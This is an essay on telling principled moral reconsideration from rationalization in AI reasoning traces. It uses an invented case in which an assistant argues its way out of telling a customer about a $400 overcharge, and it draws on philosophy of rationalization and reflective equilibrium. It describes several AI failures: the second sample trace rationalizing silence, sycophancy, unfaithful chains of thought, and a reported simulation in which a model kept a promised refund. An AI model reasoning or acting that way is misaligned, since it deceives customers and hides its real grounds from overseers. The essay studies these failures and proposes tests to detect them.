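# Telling principled moral reconsideration from rationalization in AI reasoning

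## What is the difference between changing one's mind and making excuses?

Moral reconsideration is a change of view about whether an act is right, in response to something relevant, such as a fact the person had overlooked. Rationalization can look the same because it also involves giving reasons and reaching a new view, but something that is no evidence for that view, such as gain or the hope of approval, has guided the search for reasons. Philosophers and psychologists first studied this difference in humans. It now arises for AI too, because many AI systems write out long reasoning before they answer, and on a moral question the answer at the end sometimes contradicts the one near the start.

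### An overcharged customer

Imagine a small firm that leases office printers and uses an AI assistant to close the accounts of customers who leave. While closing one account, the assistant finds that the firm billed the March service fee twice and so took $400 too much. Its first verdict (its answer on whether an act is right, wrong or permissible) is that the firm must tell the customer. It reasons further and ends with the opposite verdict: the firm need not tell. The reasoning might run like this:

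> The March invoice lists the service fee twice. The customer paid $400 too much, so the firm must tell them. Before drafting the message, I should check the later statements. The April statement has a $400 credit with the note "duplicate March fee", and the customer's last payment was lower by that amount. They have the money back and have seen the explanation. Another notice would add nothing, so the firm need not tell them.

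Or it might run like this:

> The March invoice charges the service fee twice. The customer paid $400 too much, so the firm must tell them. But they are leaving anyway, and they have never complained. They had the invoice for months and could have checked it. $400 is not much compared with what they spent over the years. A message now might only confuse them, and reopening the account would take up staff time. Nobody expects a firm to go back over every old invoice. So the firm doesn't need to tell them.

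The credit in the first passage can justify changing the verdict because it means that the firm no longer owes the money and the customer knows what happened. Nothing in the second passage cancels the debt. A customer who has not noticed an error will not complain about it, and their failure to check the invoice does not make the $400 the firm's. Every consideration in the second passage also happens to favour keeping the money. Most readers will call the first passage a change of mind and the second a string of excuses, which is a sensible first guess but combines several judgments that need different evidence.

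### Models, traces and rewards

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers one predicted piece at a time. The printer firm's assistant is a language model with instructions from the firm and access to its records. Many current systems are reasoning models, which *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes as producing an explicit series of steps before the final answer. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The two passages above are invented traces.

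After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reward. The model produces sample answers, a person or another model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a small example. Claude wrote two responses to each of a set of made-up relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each response followed the company's written description of good behaviour.

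A model can get good grades for things other than being right. One possible result is sycophancy, in which the model sides with or tries to please the person it is talking to. In Anthropic's everyday examples, a model agrees that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story, or that quitting a job tomorrow with no plan "sounds like the right call". Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness and empathy makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when a user pushes back. If the printer firm's owner had remarked that old invoices are a headache, a sycophantic assistant would have leaned towards the second trace. A trained habit of finishing tasks with as little fuss as possible could have the same effect even if the owner weren't in the conversation.

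Traces are often unreliable records of how models reach their answers, so reading them is not a reliable way to look for such influences. A faithful trace gives the considerations that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses this idea to propose a simple test. If the answer depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. Removing the credit from the first trace, for example, should return the verdict to "must tell"; if the verdict doesn't change, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same requirement in terms of how the prompt affects the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer affects it through the trace, whereas in unfaithful reasoning the prompt affects the answer directly, and the trace may be plausible without being part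 of the process.

A moral verdict can depend on the reasons in the trace and still be distorted. The answer might depend on the weak reasons in the second trace, so that deleting them changes it back to "must tell". But the firm's interest could still have determined which reasons the assistant wrote down. The distortion would then enter between the prompt and the trace, and a test that only edits the trace and checks the answer would miss it.

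### Correct verdicts, good reasons and operative reasons

Someone who asks whether the assistant was right to change its verdict could have any of three questions in mind:

- Is the new verdict correct?
- Do the stated reasons support it?
- Did those reasons produce the change? (If so, they were the operative reasons.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, which someone acts on, and both from reasons that merely explain the act. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing. Nothing favours the killing, since she is innocent. Othello thinks about what he believes Desdemona has done, not about the fact that he believes it, so what explains his act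 does not appear in his deliberation. Similarly, a pull from the firm's interest could help to explain the assistant's verdict without appearing in the trace.

A correct verdict can rest on bad reasons. Suppose the April credit exists, but the assistant that wrote the second trace never opened the April statement. The firm then has nothing left to disclose, so the verdict is correct, but only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a close parallel, in which a person glances at a stopped clock, concludes that it is five, and leaves for an appointment when it happens to be five. An evaluator who compared only final verdicts with an answer key would give the assistant full marks.

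Careful reasoning can also lead to a wrong verdict. If a clerk misfiled the April statement, and it belongs to another customer with nearly the same name, then the overcharged customer is still missing $400. The verdict in the first trace is then wrong, even though the assistant did what a careful bookkeeper would have done. Judith Thomson's well-known light switch case is similar. In it, flipping a switch at home will badly burn a neighbour through a coincidence that nobody could foresee. One ought to leave the switch alone given all the facts, though flipping it seems permissible given what one knows. Legitimate reconsideration is a change of verdict produced by considerations that bear on whether the verdict is right. It is assessed relative to what the reasoner knows, so it makes a correct verdict more likely but cannot guarantee one.

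A good reason that did not influence the verdict is harder to detect. Suppose the credit in the first trace is genuine, so that the verdict is correct and the stated reason excellent. We could then give the assistant the same records without the credit. If it remarks that the customer never complained and again concludes that the firm need not tell, the credit probably mattered less than it seemed to. This isn't proof, because the assistant might respond to a credit when there is one and make excuses when there is none. But rereading the first trace would not have raised the doubt. The encyclopedia's example of a corrupt Chancellor is similar. She introduces a tax on sugary drinks because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. The tax would also reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, so she could give a speech about obesity in which every argument was sound without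 revealing her motive.

Even in trivial matters, a person can have a reason to do something without acting on it. Someone may know that vacuuming early will save time and also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and do it for only one of those reasons. A person can also act on a reason in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rescuer who runs into a burning house because a child is trapped there, but who cares only about the praise and the reward. The child's danger is a moral reason to act, but it does not move the rescuer as one. The assistant might likewise respond to the credit only because it excuses the firm. If a credit of $40 would also have settled the matter, that would be a sign that the assistant was not responding to what the customer is owed.

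Finally, bad reasons can be the real cause of an answer. If the considerations in the second trace changed the answer and the firm's interest played no part, the assistant reasoned badly but did not rationalize. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging whether traces are faithful, counts flawed but genuine reasoning as faithful. It applies the label "post-hoc rationalization" when a model arrives at an answer first and then writes an explanation for it. The weakness of the reasons in the second trace is therefore grounds for suspicion, especially since they all favor the same side, but a model that is simply poor at ethics could have written the same lines.

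Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to draw a related distinction. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes from Haas and colleagues the distinction between moral performance, or producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, or the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitments underneath, which is a problem for tests that look only at outputs. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) treats the relation between a model's moral explanations and the processes behind its outputs as a central question for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The distinction between performance and competence doesn't fully separate reconsideration from rationalization, because competence is a general capacity. An assistant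 that has it could still rationalize in a particular case, as competent people do.

### What "motive" means for a model

"Motive" and "excuse" are words from human psychology, but in a model, a motive is a measurable influence on the answer. One could give the assistant the overcharge case a hundred times with the firm paying the refund, and a hundred times with an insurer paying it at no cost to the firm. The customer is owed the same money and the same explanation in both versions. If the assistant concludes "need not tell" far more often when the firm pays, and the gap is larger than the variation from repeating the same question, then the cost to the firm influences the verdict.

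That finding would imply nothing about feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. One can accept this and still measure the pull, because measuring it does not require assuming that the model wants anything.

### Advice and unsupervised work

Many people already bring moral questions to these systems. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the monthly users of conversational AI at more than a billion and gives "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" as an example of the judgments people request. In a sample of Claude conversations that Anthropic drew in March and April 2026, roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and Anthropic sorted these into nine domains, including ethics. Questions like the one about the manager have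 no agreed answer that the user could check the reply against, so the user has to rely largely on the reasons. If those reasons did not produce the verdict, they are a poor guide to how far to trust it. The manager might have described the same quarrel to the same model and received the opposite verdict, with reasons that read just as well.

The stakes change again when the model acts, because its moral verdict may take effect before anyone has read it. At the printer firm, the assistant closes the account without sending a message, so the customer, who has the most reason to object, never learns that there was a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Nearly half of the tool use Anthropic observed was in software engineering, with smaller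 shares in customer service, sales and finance. By February 2026, some systems of several agents were already operating on their own for hours.

Sometimes a model's explanation includes the incentive behind its decision. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulated business in which a Claude model agreed to refund a customer for an expired snack and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". An owner who read that explanation would know what had influenced the model. The second trace at the printer firm includes staff time and the customer's possible confusion, but not what the firm gains by keeping the $400.

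## What makes a piece of reasoning a rationalization?

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, explain rationalization with a case close to the printer firm's. A man at a newsstand accidentally gives a customer, Dana, a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana notices at once and first thinks that she got lucky and needn't say anything. She thinks anyone who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers. As she walks away, she also tells herself that a couple of last week's papers were wet, so she has been overpaying him, and that almost everyone keeps incorrect change when it favours them. If she had seen somebody else get the extra money, she would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it.

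Four things together make this a rationalization. Before she has an argument for it, Dana favours the conclusion that she may keep quiet. She favours it because she wants the money. That wish is a distorting factor, since it makes the conclusion attractive without being evidence for it. The same wish then biases her search for a justification by lowering the standard a reason has to meet. Finally, the justification she settles on doesn't mention the wish.

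If any of the four were missing, Dana would not be rationalizing. If she had no leaning and reasoned badly, she would be making an ordinary mistake about what customers owe to shopkeepers. If she favoured keeping the bill because the man already owed her $19 from the day before, she would have good grounds from the start. She might also want the money but still consider the question fairly, for instance by asking what she would say if the bill had gone to the next customer. And if she told herself that she was keeping the $20 because she wanted it, she would be greedy but not rationalizing. The Claude model that kept a customer's refund because "every dollar matters" was just as open about its reason.

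Schwitzgebel and Ellis also require minimal sincerity. Dana has to accept, at least for a moment, that her reasons support her view, so a deliberate lie doesn't count. Strictly, she rationalizes the belief that keeping the money is permissible, and she rationalizes the act through that belief.

The bias can be slight. In another of their examples, Miguel has a reason that he would normally think gives a belief slight support, but he becomes moderately confident because he favours the belief. If he is only a little surer than he should be, they hesitate to call it full rationalization, and they see no sharp line between him and Dana. Small biases can add up, though. A moral question requires many judgments that bias can affect, such as which facts to consider, whether an objection is serious and whose opinion deserves weight. Someone who is slightly biased in each of them can reach a very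 different conclusion from an unbiased person. The same can happen in a long reasoning trace, even if no single step looks like an excuse.

### Two tests of the reasons

To help detect rationalization, Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two counterfactual tests, which concern what the person would have thought if things had been different:

- Test A: if these reasons had not been available, would the person have stayed about as confident, either by finding other reasons or by giving up the attempt to justify the view?
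- Test B: if the preference had been absent, would the person have regarded these reasons as enough for that much confidence?

A yes to Test A and a no to Test B suggest rationalization, and Dana's case gives both answers. If the newspapers had been dry, she would have found another reason to keep the $20, and if a stranger had received the money instead, she would not have thought wet newspapers justified the stranger in keeping it.

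Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the tests diagnostic, but neither necessary nor sufficient for rationalization. Fever is a similar sign of infection, since some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes.

Test A can miss a rationalization because even people who badly want a conclusion usually need a minimally plausible case for it, and may have to abandon the conclusion if they can't find one. The standard source for this limit is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, "The case for motivated reasoning". Dana might have handed back the $20 if she hadn't thought of any excuses. Her verdict would then depend on having excuses, so the answer to Test A would be no, even though her wish for the money led her to them. Test B has a different gap, because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds an argument good enough that an impartial person would accept it too.

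The tests can also raise false alarms. Most people are sure that it is wrong to kill an unwilling person and use the organs to save five others. If a philosopher refuted someone's favourite argument for that view, the person would probably look for another and stay just as sure, so the answer to Test A would be yes. But Schwitzgebel and Ellis hold that someone who is justified in trusting an intuition may look for an argument to support it. Searching for reasons after reaching a view is often reasonable, and becomes rationalization only when a distorting factor guides the search.

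Warranted suspicion has the same effect on Test B. If a study by the Ice Cream Manufacturers' Advocacy Group found that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life, a sensible reader would expect a flaw, look for one, and conclude on fairly light evidence that healthier people probably ended up in the ice cream group. That evidence wouldn't have seemed enough without the initial suspicion, but the suspicion is reasonable given who ran the study. So the tests can show that a preference strongly influenced a conclusion, but someone still has to judge whether the preference was a distortion. An assistant that is inclined to tell customers about overcharges, and looks for arguments for doing so, isn't rationalizing merely because it has that inclination.

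### When a biased start finds good grounds

Someone whose search for reasons begins in bias can still find good ones. In what Schwitzgebel and Ellis call basis shifting, a person adopts a conclusion without good warrant, explores the issue, and by luck finds fully satisfactory grounds, which become the new basis of the view.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015) described a mathematician who believes a claim in a difficult area, looks for an argument that colleagues will accept, and finds a good one by following a minor hunch. She may even decide that her original reason was poor. It would be odd to accuse her of rationalizing. Schwitzgebel's answer to worries of this kind was that once the person finds the new justification compelling, it becomes a cause of the belief, perhaps alongside the old one.

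Suppose the printer firm's assistant opened the April statement only because it was looking for a way out, and found the $400 credit there. Deleting the credit, as with the first trace, would help show whether the verdict now rests on it. The new grounds also have to be good enough, and a one-sided search can stop too early, for example before a May entry in which the firm cancelled the credit. A claim that the basis has changed therefore needs checking. Schwitzgebel and Ellis remark that philosophers who recognize bias in their past could use such a claim to defend views that have hardly changed, and that in some cases this might even be reasonable.

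A distortion can also come from earlier reasoning than the piece being examined. Some time after the newsstand, Dana sees Julio keep extra change from a café worker. She reasons that her own case was fine and his is no different, so his is fine too. This inference is not a rationalization, since she draws it soberly from what she already believes, but she would never have reached it without her earlier rationalization. An assistant that closes many accounts could treat its own past decisions in the same way. If its notes contain a rule that the firm need not report overcharges to departing customers, it can apply that rule consistently to the next account, and an evaluator who read only the new trace would find no biased search.

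### People who run out of reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's best-known study comes close to running Test A on people. As Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe it, participants hear about Julie and Mark, a sister and brother who decide to have sex once while travelling in Europe. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, tell nobody and never do it again, and it brings them closer together. Most participants judge that it was wrong. A participant might first mention birth defects. When reminded of the contraception, she might say that it will harm the relationship, and when that fails too, she tries another reason. Eventually she says that she can't explain why it's wrong but just knows that it is. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He argues that the judgment comes from a commitment to purity, grounded in disgust.

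If disgust is poor evidence that an act is immoral, the participants look like rationalizers, because they keep their verdict after each of their reasons is refuted. But in a 2015 paper on the same story, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that many participants did not believe its assurances that no harm would follow. Someone who still expects the relationship to suffer has a reason for the verdict, and an interviewer who rules that reason out has not shown that it played no part. Even if Haidt's description is right, persistence would fit a well-founded intuition as well as it fits disgust, for the same reason as in the organ case. Haidt's study is better evidence that people keep their moral verdicts after losing arguments than that those verdicts came from something morally irrelevant.

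Other experiments suggest that stated reasons often do guide moral judgment. In their commentary on Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologists Dahl and Waltzer describe two studies in which they and their colleagues interviewed adolescents and adults about pushing one person to his death to save five others. In the first study, 81% said this would be wrong, and nearly half of those gave as a reason that the victim had no involvement in the situation. In the second study, the victim had tried to kill the five, and 27% thought it wrong to push him. The results concern groups, so some individuals may still have been rationalizing, but such a large shift in the direction the stated reason predicts is hard to reconcile with the view that moral reasons rarely affect moral judgments.

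A college admissions study by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002), which Schwitzgebel and Ellis also discuss, is closer to Test B. Participants evaluated Black and White applicants who had either high test scores and mediocre school results or the reverse, then ranked how much each kind of achievement should matter. Participants who had scored high on an earlier measure of prejudice tended to rank test scores first when the Black applicant had low test scores, and school results first when the Black applicant's school results were weaker. Either ranking is defensible on its own, so a single participant's answer could not reveal the bias. Comparing answers reveals it, because the preferred standard changed depending on which one would hurt the Black applicant.

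### Mismatch, pretence and useful fictions

Many philosophers, including Robert Audi in a 1985 article, describe rationalization more simply, as a mismatch between the reasons someone gives for a view or an act and what really explains it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept this as a broad description and add the biased search. In *A Theory of Rationalization*, Schwitzgebel had tried to define rationalization by the mismatch alone. He proposed that a person rationalizes if she believes something, tries to justify it, comes to accept some justification as her grounds, and the causes of her belief are "very different" from those grounds.

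He admitted that the last condition was hard to state precisely. Most beliefs have a long and complicated causal history, and some mismatches are harmless. A person may think that Isaura told her something when it was Isaura's husband Jeffrey, but what matters is that someone trustworthy said it. The condition also can't require that the stated reasons have no influence at all, because an excuse, once found, typically helps sustain the belief.

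That last difficulty matters for the overcharge case, where the excuses might produce the verdict even though they were selected because of the firm's interest. The reasons would then match the causes at the final step. A defender of the mismatch view could answer that the firm's interest is still an earlier cause. But the defender would then have to say which earlier causes count, and the natural answer is those that biased the search.

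D'Cruz (2014) argues in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense* that rationalization is worse than bias because the rationalizer only pretends to inquire. His example is Fred, an academic whose paper a journal has rejected with detailed criticisms. Fred tells himself that his work is too original, that nobody could read all the literature, and that the referees are lazy or plan to steal his ideas. A biased inquirer may demand less evidence for the welcome answer but still wants to know which answer is true. Fred settled on his conclusion beforehand and is looking for a plausible story to support it, so truth constrains him only indirectly, through his need to sound like someone who is following the evidence.

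A companion paper, *Rationalization as performative pretense* (2014), illustrates this with a conversation from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father that he will help his half-sisters, and he means to give them £3,000. He discusses it with his wife, Fanny, and halves the gift because they have a son to think of and his father never named a sum. He then considers giving the sisters' mother £100 a year, but Fanny objects that people with an annuity "always live forever". He decides that £50 now and then would be enough, and finally settles on nothing beyond neighbourly kindness. Several of the couple's points are true, and they weigh them one by one. Like the printer firm's assistant, John starts from the more expensive verdict and argues his way to the cheaper one. So the conclusion a rationalizer favours in advance need not be the one they state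 first.

D'Cruz finds the Dashwoods puzzling. Philosophers widely agree that a person who consciously deliberates about what to believe can settle the question only by considerations that seem relevant to what is true. An offer of a million dollars gives someone a motive to believe that the earth is flat, but it won't persuade them. The Dashwoods are clever enough to know that their reasons don't settle what they owe, yet they reach their conclusion from those reasons anyway. D'Cruz's explanation is that they make believe that the reasons are sufficient, and end up with an attitude of pretence that functions in most ways like a belief. He adds that when a friend exposes such a story, we feel that we knew all along how flimsy it was.

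One objection is that nobody can pretend without noticing. D'Cruz compares the rationalizer to a method actor absorbed in a role, but he concedes that the actor chose the role beforehand, and he is willing to let critics call it "pretense-like rationalization" instead. His account fits Fred and Fanny well. It fits the admissions study less well, because most of the prejudiced participants would presumably have denied being prejudiced and may not have known their standards were moving. The account is probably too narrow to define all rationalization.

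Cushman, a psychologist, defends rationalization, which he calls a useful fiction. In his sense, a person rationalizes by acting first, then making up beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then adopting them. Suppose someone recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. She explains her reaction by supposing that snakes are dangerous, and comes to believe it. Her explanation is false, because no such belief made her recoil, but the belief is true and useful. Instincts, habits and social norms carry information from evolution, experience or culture, and rationalization turns some of it into beliefs and desires that a person can reason with.

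Ellis and Schwitzgebel replied in *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) that this isn't the typical case. Dana rationalizes a judgment as well as an act, and she does so before she takes the money, perhaps because she couldn't take it otherwise. They also describe a problem that remains even when rationalization is useful. In an open exchange, a person's view depends on the reason they state, so refuting that reason can change their mind. But if Dana wants the money enough, she will respond to a refutation by finding another reason, and the real basis of her view will stay hidden.

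Cushman accepted the distinction, and now separates self-serving rationalization like Dana's from a "self-benefitting" kind that improves later reasoning. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka, in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, dispute that even the second kind makes people's beliefs more accurate. The psychologist Jesse Graham raised a further problem for moral verdicts, which Cushman granted. What has helped people to survive or groups to hold together may still be morally wrong. For example, a firm's habit of keeping quiet about overcharges may be good evidence of what is profitable but no evidence of what the firm owes its customers.

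### Which accounts fit a language model?

D'Cruz's account is hard to apply to language models because it requires the reasoner to know that the reasons are insufficient and pretend that they are sufficient, and there is no agreed way to establish that a model does this. It is easier to check whether the model can recognize that the reasons are weak. An evaluator could give the assistant the excuses from the second trace, attribute them to an unrelated firm, and ask whether they justify silence. If the assistant rejects them for the other firm but accepts them for its own, it can recognize that the reasons are weak and still rely on them. But this check is Test B, which works whether or not the model is pretending.

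Cushman's account requires the reasoner to go on to adopt beliefs and desires. A model doesn't ordinarily change when it reasons about one case, although the text it has written can influence what it writes next. His central idea is still useful as a warning that reasons produced after a verdict aren't always a sign of distortion. For example, training may have given a model a sound tendency to report billing errors, even if the model produces a good argument for doing so only after it has given its verdict. Whether the tendency counts as a distorting factor depends on whether training rewarded verdicts for being right or for something else, such as pleasing the firm.

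The mismatch view requires only stated reasons and causes, and a model has both. The overcharge case exposed the view's weakness. Kunda's limit also applies to models, as a prediction. If a model is biased towards silence but needs presentable excuses for it, "need not tell" should become rarer as the excuses disappear, for instance when the customer has complained, is staying with the firm and has asked for a check of old invoices.

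Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account needs some adapting for AI models, because it refers to a desire to show that the conclusion is rational. In the comments on *A Theory of Rationalization*, though, Schwitzgebel explained that he meant nothing very conscious or intellectual, only the kind of goal-directedness found in the way people habitually shift their weight when they walk. For a model, the desire can be replaced with some influence on the search for reasons that makes those on one side more likely to appear in the trace, or lets weaker ones pass. The sincerity condition also needs a counterpart, because if the firm had told the assistant to write the best possible case for silence, the result would be advocacy on request rather than rationalization.

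Both tests then apply with little change, and they are easier to run on a model than on a person. Dana would remember her earlier visits to the newsstand, but an evaluator can rerun a model as often as needed without it remembering earlier runs. The evaluator can remove the excuses for Test A, or remove the firm's gain for Test B, for example by having an insurer pay the refund. Researchers have begun to run such experiments.

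On the translated account, a system rationalizes only if a pull affects which justifications it offers and those justifications leave the pull out. One could fairly object that this stretches the word "rationalization". Several philosophers who commented on Cushman's article discuss the idea that one can predict even a thermostat by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. If a pull were enough for rationalization, a thermostat in a draught would seem to rationalize when it overheats the room. The account excludes the thermostat because it gives no reasons, and it also excludes a model that gives only a verdict, however biased that verdict is.

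A second, stronger objection is that "rationalization" is normally an accusation. D'Cruz takes people's contempt for someone like Fred as a sign that rationalizing is something a person does, not something that merely happens to them. The word loses that part of its meaning when applied to a model, and a reader who dislikes the loss could call it "steered justification" and run the same tests. The practical problem that Ellis and Schwitzgebel identified remains, whether or not anyone is to blame. If the printer firm's owner pointed out that no customer could have spotted the duplicate fee, the assistant might agree and mention the staff time instead. The owner would then be arguing against reasons that the verdict doesn't depend on.

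## When is it right to give up a considered moral judgment?

The printer firm's assistant first judged, as most people would, that the firm must tell the customer, and then gave up that judgment. People sometimes have to give up a moral judgment too, because it conflicts with another of their moral beliefs. The best-known account of how to settle such conflicts is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and Norman Daniels later developed. A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting their judgments, principles and background theories until they fit together.

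### From first judgments to equilibrium

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, gives the basic method as a recipe:

1. Start with your moral judgments, whether about single cases ("What he did was wrong because it hurt her") or general ("One ought to keep one's promises").
2. Set aside those you made in poor conditions. The rest are your considered judgments.
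3. Propose principles that would explain the considered judgments.
4. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise one of them.
5. Repeat until no conflicts remain.

At the second step, Rawls asks whether the person knew the relevant facts, was calm, wanted to get the answer right, and had nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also lets people discard judgments they hold only hesitantly. At the fourth step, neither judgments nor principles have priority, so a judgment about one case can overturn a general principle, and a principle that explains many judgments well can overturn a judgment that doesn't fit it.

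Someone could follow this method and only make their prejudices more consistent. Rawls and Daniels therefore distinguish this narrow version from a wide one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats as standard. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about subjects like human psychology and how societies work. Ideally they would consider every plausible rival, but Rawls doubted that anyone could, and he compared his own theory with only a few familiar ones.

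Daniels added an independence constraint, which requires background theories to have some support besides the judgments that the principles are meant to explain. Suppose the printer firm's owner defends staying silent about overcharges by theorizing that customers who don't check their invoices have accepted the risk of errors. If the only ground for this theory is the conviction that silence is fine, the theory gives that conviction no additional support. Evidence about what customers understand when they sign a lease would be independent support.

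### Huckleberry Finn and the frightened child

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is helping Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi on a raft. As they get closer to free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. By the rules he grew up with, Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and helping Jim is stealing from her. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck can't go through with it and tells them the man is white.

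Jonathan Bennett discusses this episode in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Huck thinks he did wrong out of weakness, and he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong. He never concludes that slavery is wrong. Bennett thinks that Huck's sympathy was sound and his morality bad, and that people should use their sympathies to check their principles. In Rawls's terms, Huck's feeling that he must not betray Jim conflicted with his principle about property, and he should have given up the principle. It treats Jim as a possession and gives no weight to what happens to him, which is what Huck was responding to. That is a better reason to give it up than the strength of Huck's feeling, which isn't enough on its own.

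Bennett also describes a case in which someone should act on principle rather than feeling. A sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Her sympathy would lead her to hold on to him, but she should follow the principle that parents should get sick children treated. In following it, she can still treat his fear as a reason to be quick and gentle, while also taking account of his illness, which is easy to lose sight of while he is screaming.

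In both cases, the view to keep is the one that takes account of something important the other leaves out. A view is not better just because it is general or principled. Bennett's other example is Heinrich Himmler, who admitted that mass murder was hard on the men who carried it out and urged them to overcome their reluctance for the sake of a principle.

### A score for each position

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow method into a formula that a computer can apply. A position in their model has two parts: the person's commitments, meaning the claims they accept, and a theory, meaning a set of principles. The position's score, Z, combines three qualities:

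Z = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. Account is how closely the theory matches the person's current commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory implies more with fewer principles. Faithfulness is how far the person has kept their initial commitments.

Each quality equals 1 − x², where x is a shortfall:

- For account, x is the number of mismatches divided by the number of questions at issue. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as one mismatch, and an implication that the person hasn't taken a view on counts as 0.3.
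- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of claims the theory implies.
- For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments the person has abandoned, divided by the number of questions at issue.

The person picks the theory that scores highest with their initial commitments. They then hold that theory fixed and pick the commitments that score highest with it, and they alternate between these two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the score never falls and that the process always stops.

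To see how the weights matter, suppose the printer firm's owner starts with three commitments:

1. The firm must tell the departing customer, who hasn't asked, about the $400 overcharge.
2. The firm must tell a customer who asks about their bill that it overcharged them by $400.
3. The firm need not tell a customer who hasn't asked about a five-cent overcharge.

The owner considers two theories. The strict theory has one principle, that the firm must tell customers about every overcharge. It implies the first two judgments and contradicts the third. The threshold theory has two principles, that the firm must report overcharges of a dollar or more and that it may ignore smaller ones. It implies all three judgments.

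For simplicity, we can count only these three judgments as the questions at issue and as each theory's implications. A single mismatch, extra principle or abandoned judgment then lowers the relevant quality from 1 to 1 − (1/3)², or about 0.889.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z if s = 0.55, f = 0.10 | Z if s = 0.10, f = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict theory, all judgments kept | 0.889 | 1 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
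| Strict theory, five-cent judgment reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.989 | 0.939 |
| Threshold theory, all judgments kept | 1 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.939 | 0.989 |

The weight on account is 0.35 in both columns. The first column uses the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' examples. With these, the strict theory fits the starting judgments better overall (0.961 against 0.939), so the owner adopts it, then raises the score to 0.989 by deciding that the firm must report even five cents. In the second column, the threshold theory scores higher from the start, and the owner revises nothing. The same judgments and theories lead to different conclusions because the owner cares more about simplicity in the first column and more about keeping the original judgments in the second.

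The order of the steps can matter too. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the owner picks the threshold theory, scores 0.961 and stops. The strict theory with the five-cent judgment reversed would score 0.989, but the owner would have to change the theory and the judgment together, because either change alone lowers the score. When Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95% of the runs ended at a highest-scoring position, compared with 88% when they varied the weights at random instead.

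Critics often complain that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and they leave open how to set the weights.

A single principle, that the firm must tell customers about overcharges they would want to know about, is a better option than either theory. It plausibly implies all three judgments, so it scores 1 whatever the weights. The owner can choose it only after thinking of it, so there is good reason to look for rival principles before giving up a judgment.

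### Biased starting points and rival equilibria

Reflective equilibrium starts from what people already believe, and the philosopher Richard Brandt objected that believing something firmly doesn't make it credible. A set of beliefs could fit together and still be fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined a person who calmly and confidently judges that morality requires us to kill someone at random now and then. That judgment could meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, and they argue that it could also survive the adjustments that follow.

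In *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) reply that this underestimates the wide version. The person would have to answer the many arguments against random killing and find independently plausible principles and background theories that support it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit they can't prove this impossible but think it very unlikely.

I think this reply is a good one for random killing, because hardly anything else people believe supports it. The reply is weaker against a bias that a whole society shares. Huck's principle about property fitted the law and the views of almost every adult he knew. A careful thinker in his town could have found plenty of principles and background theories to support it.

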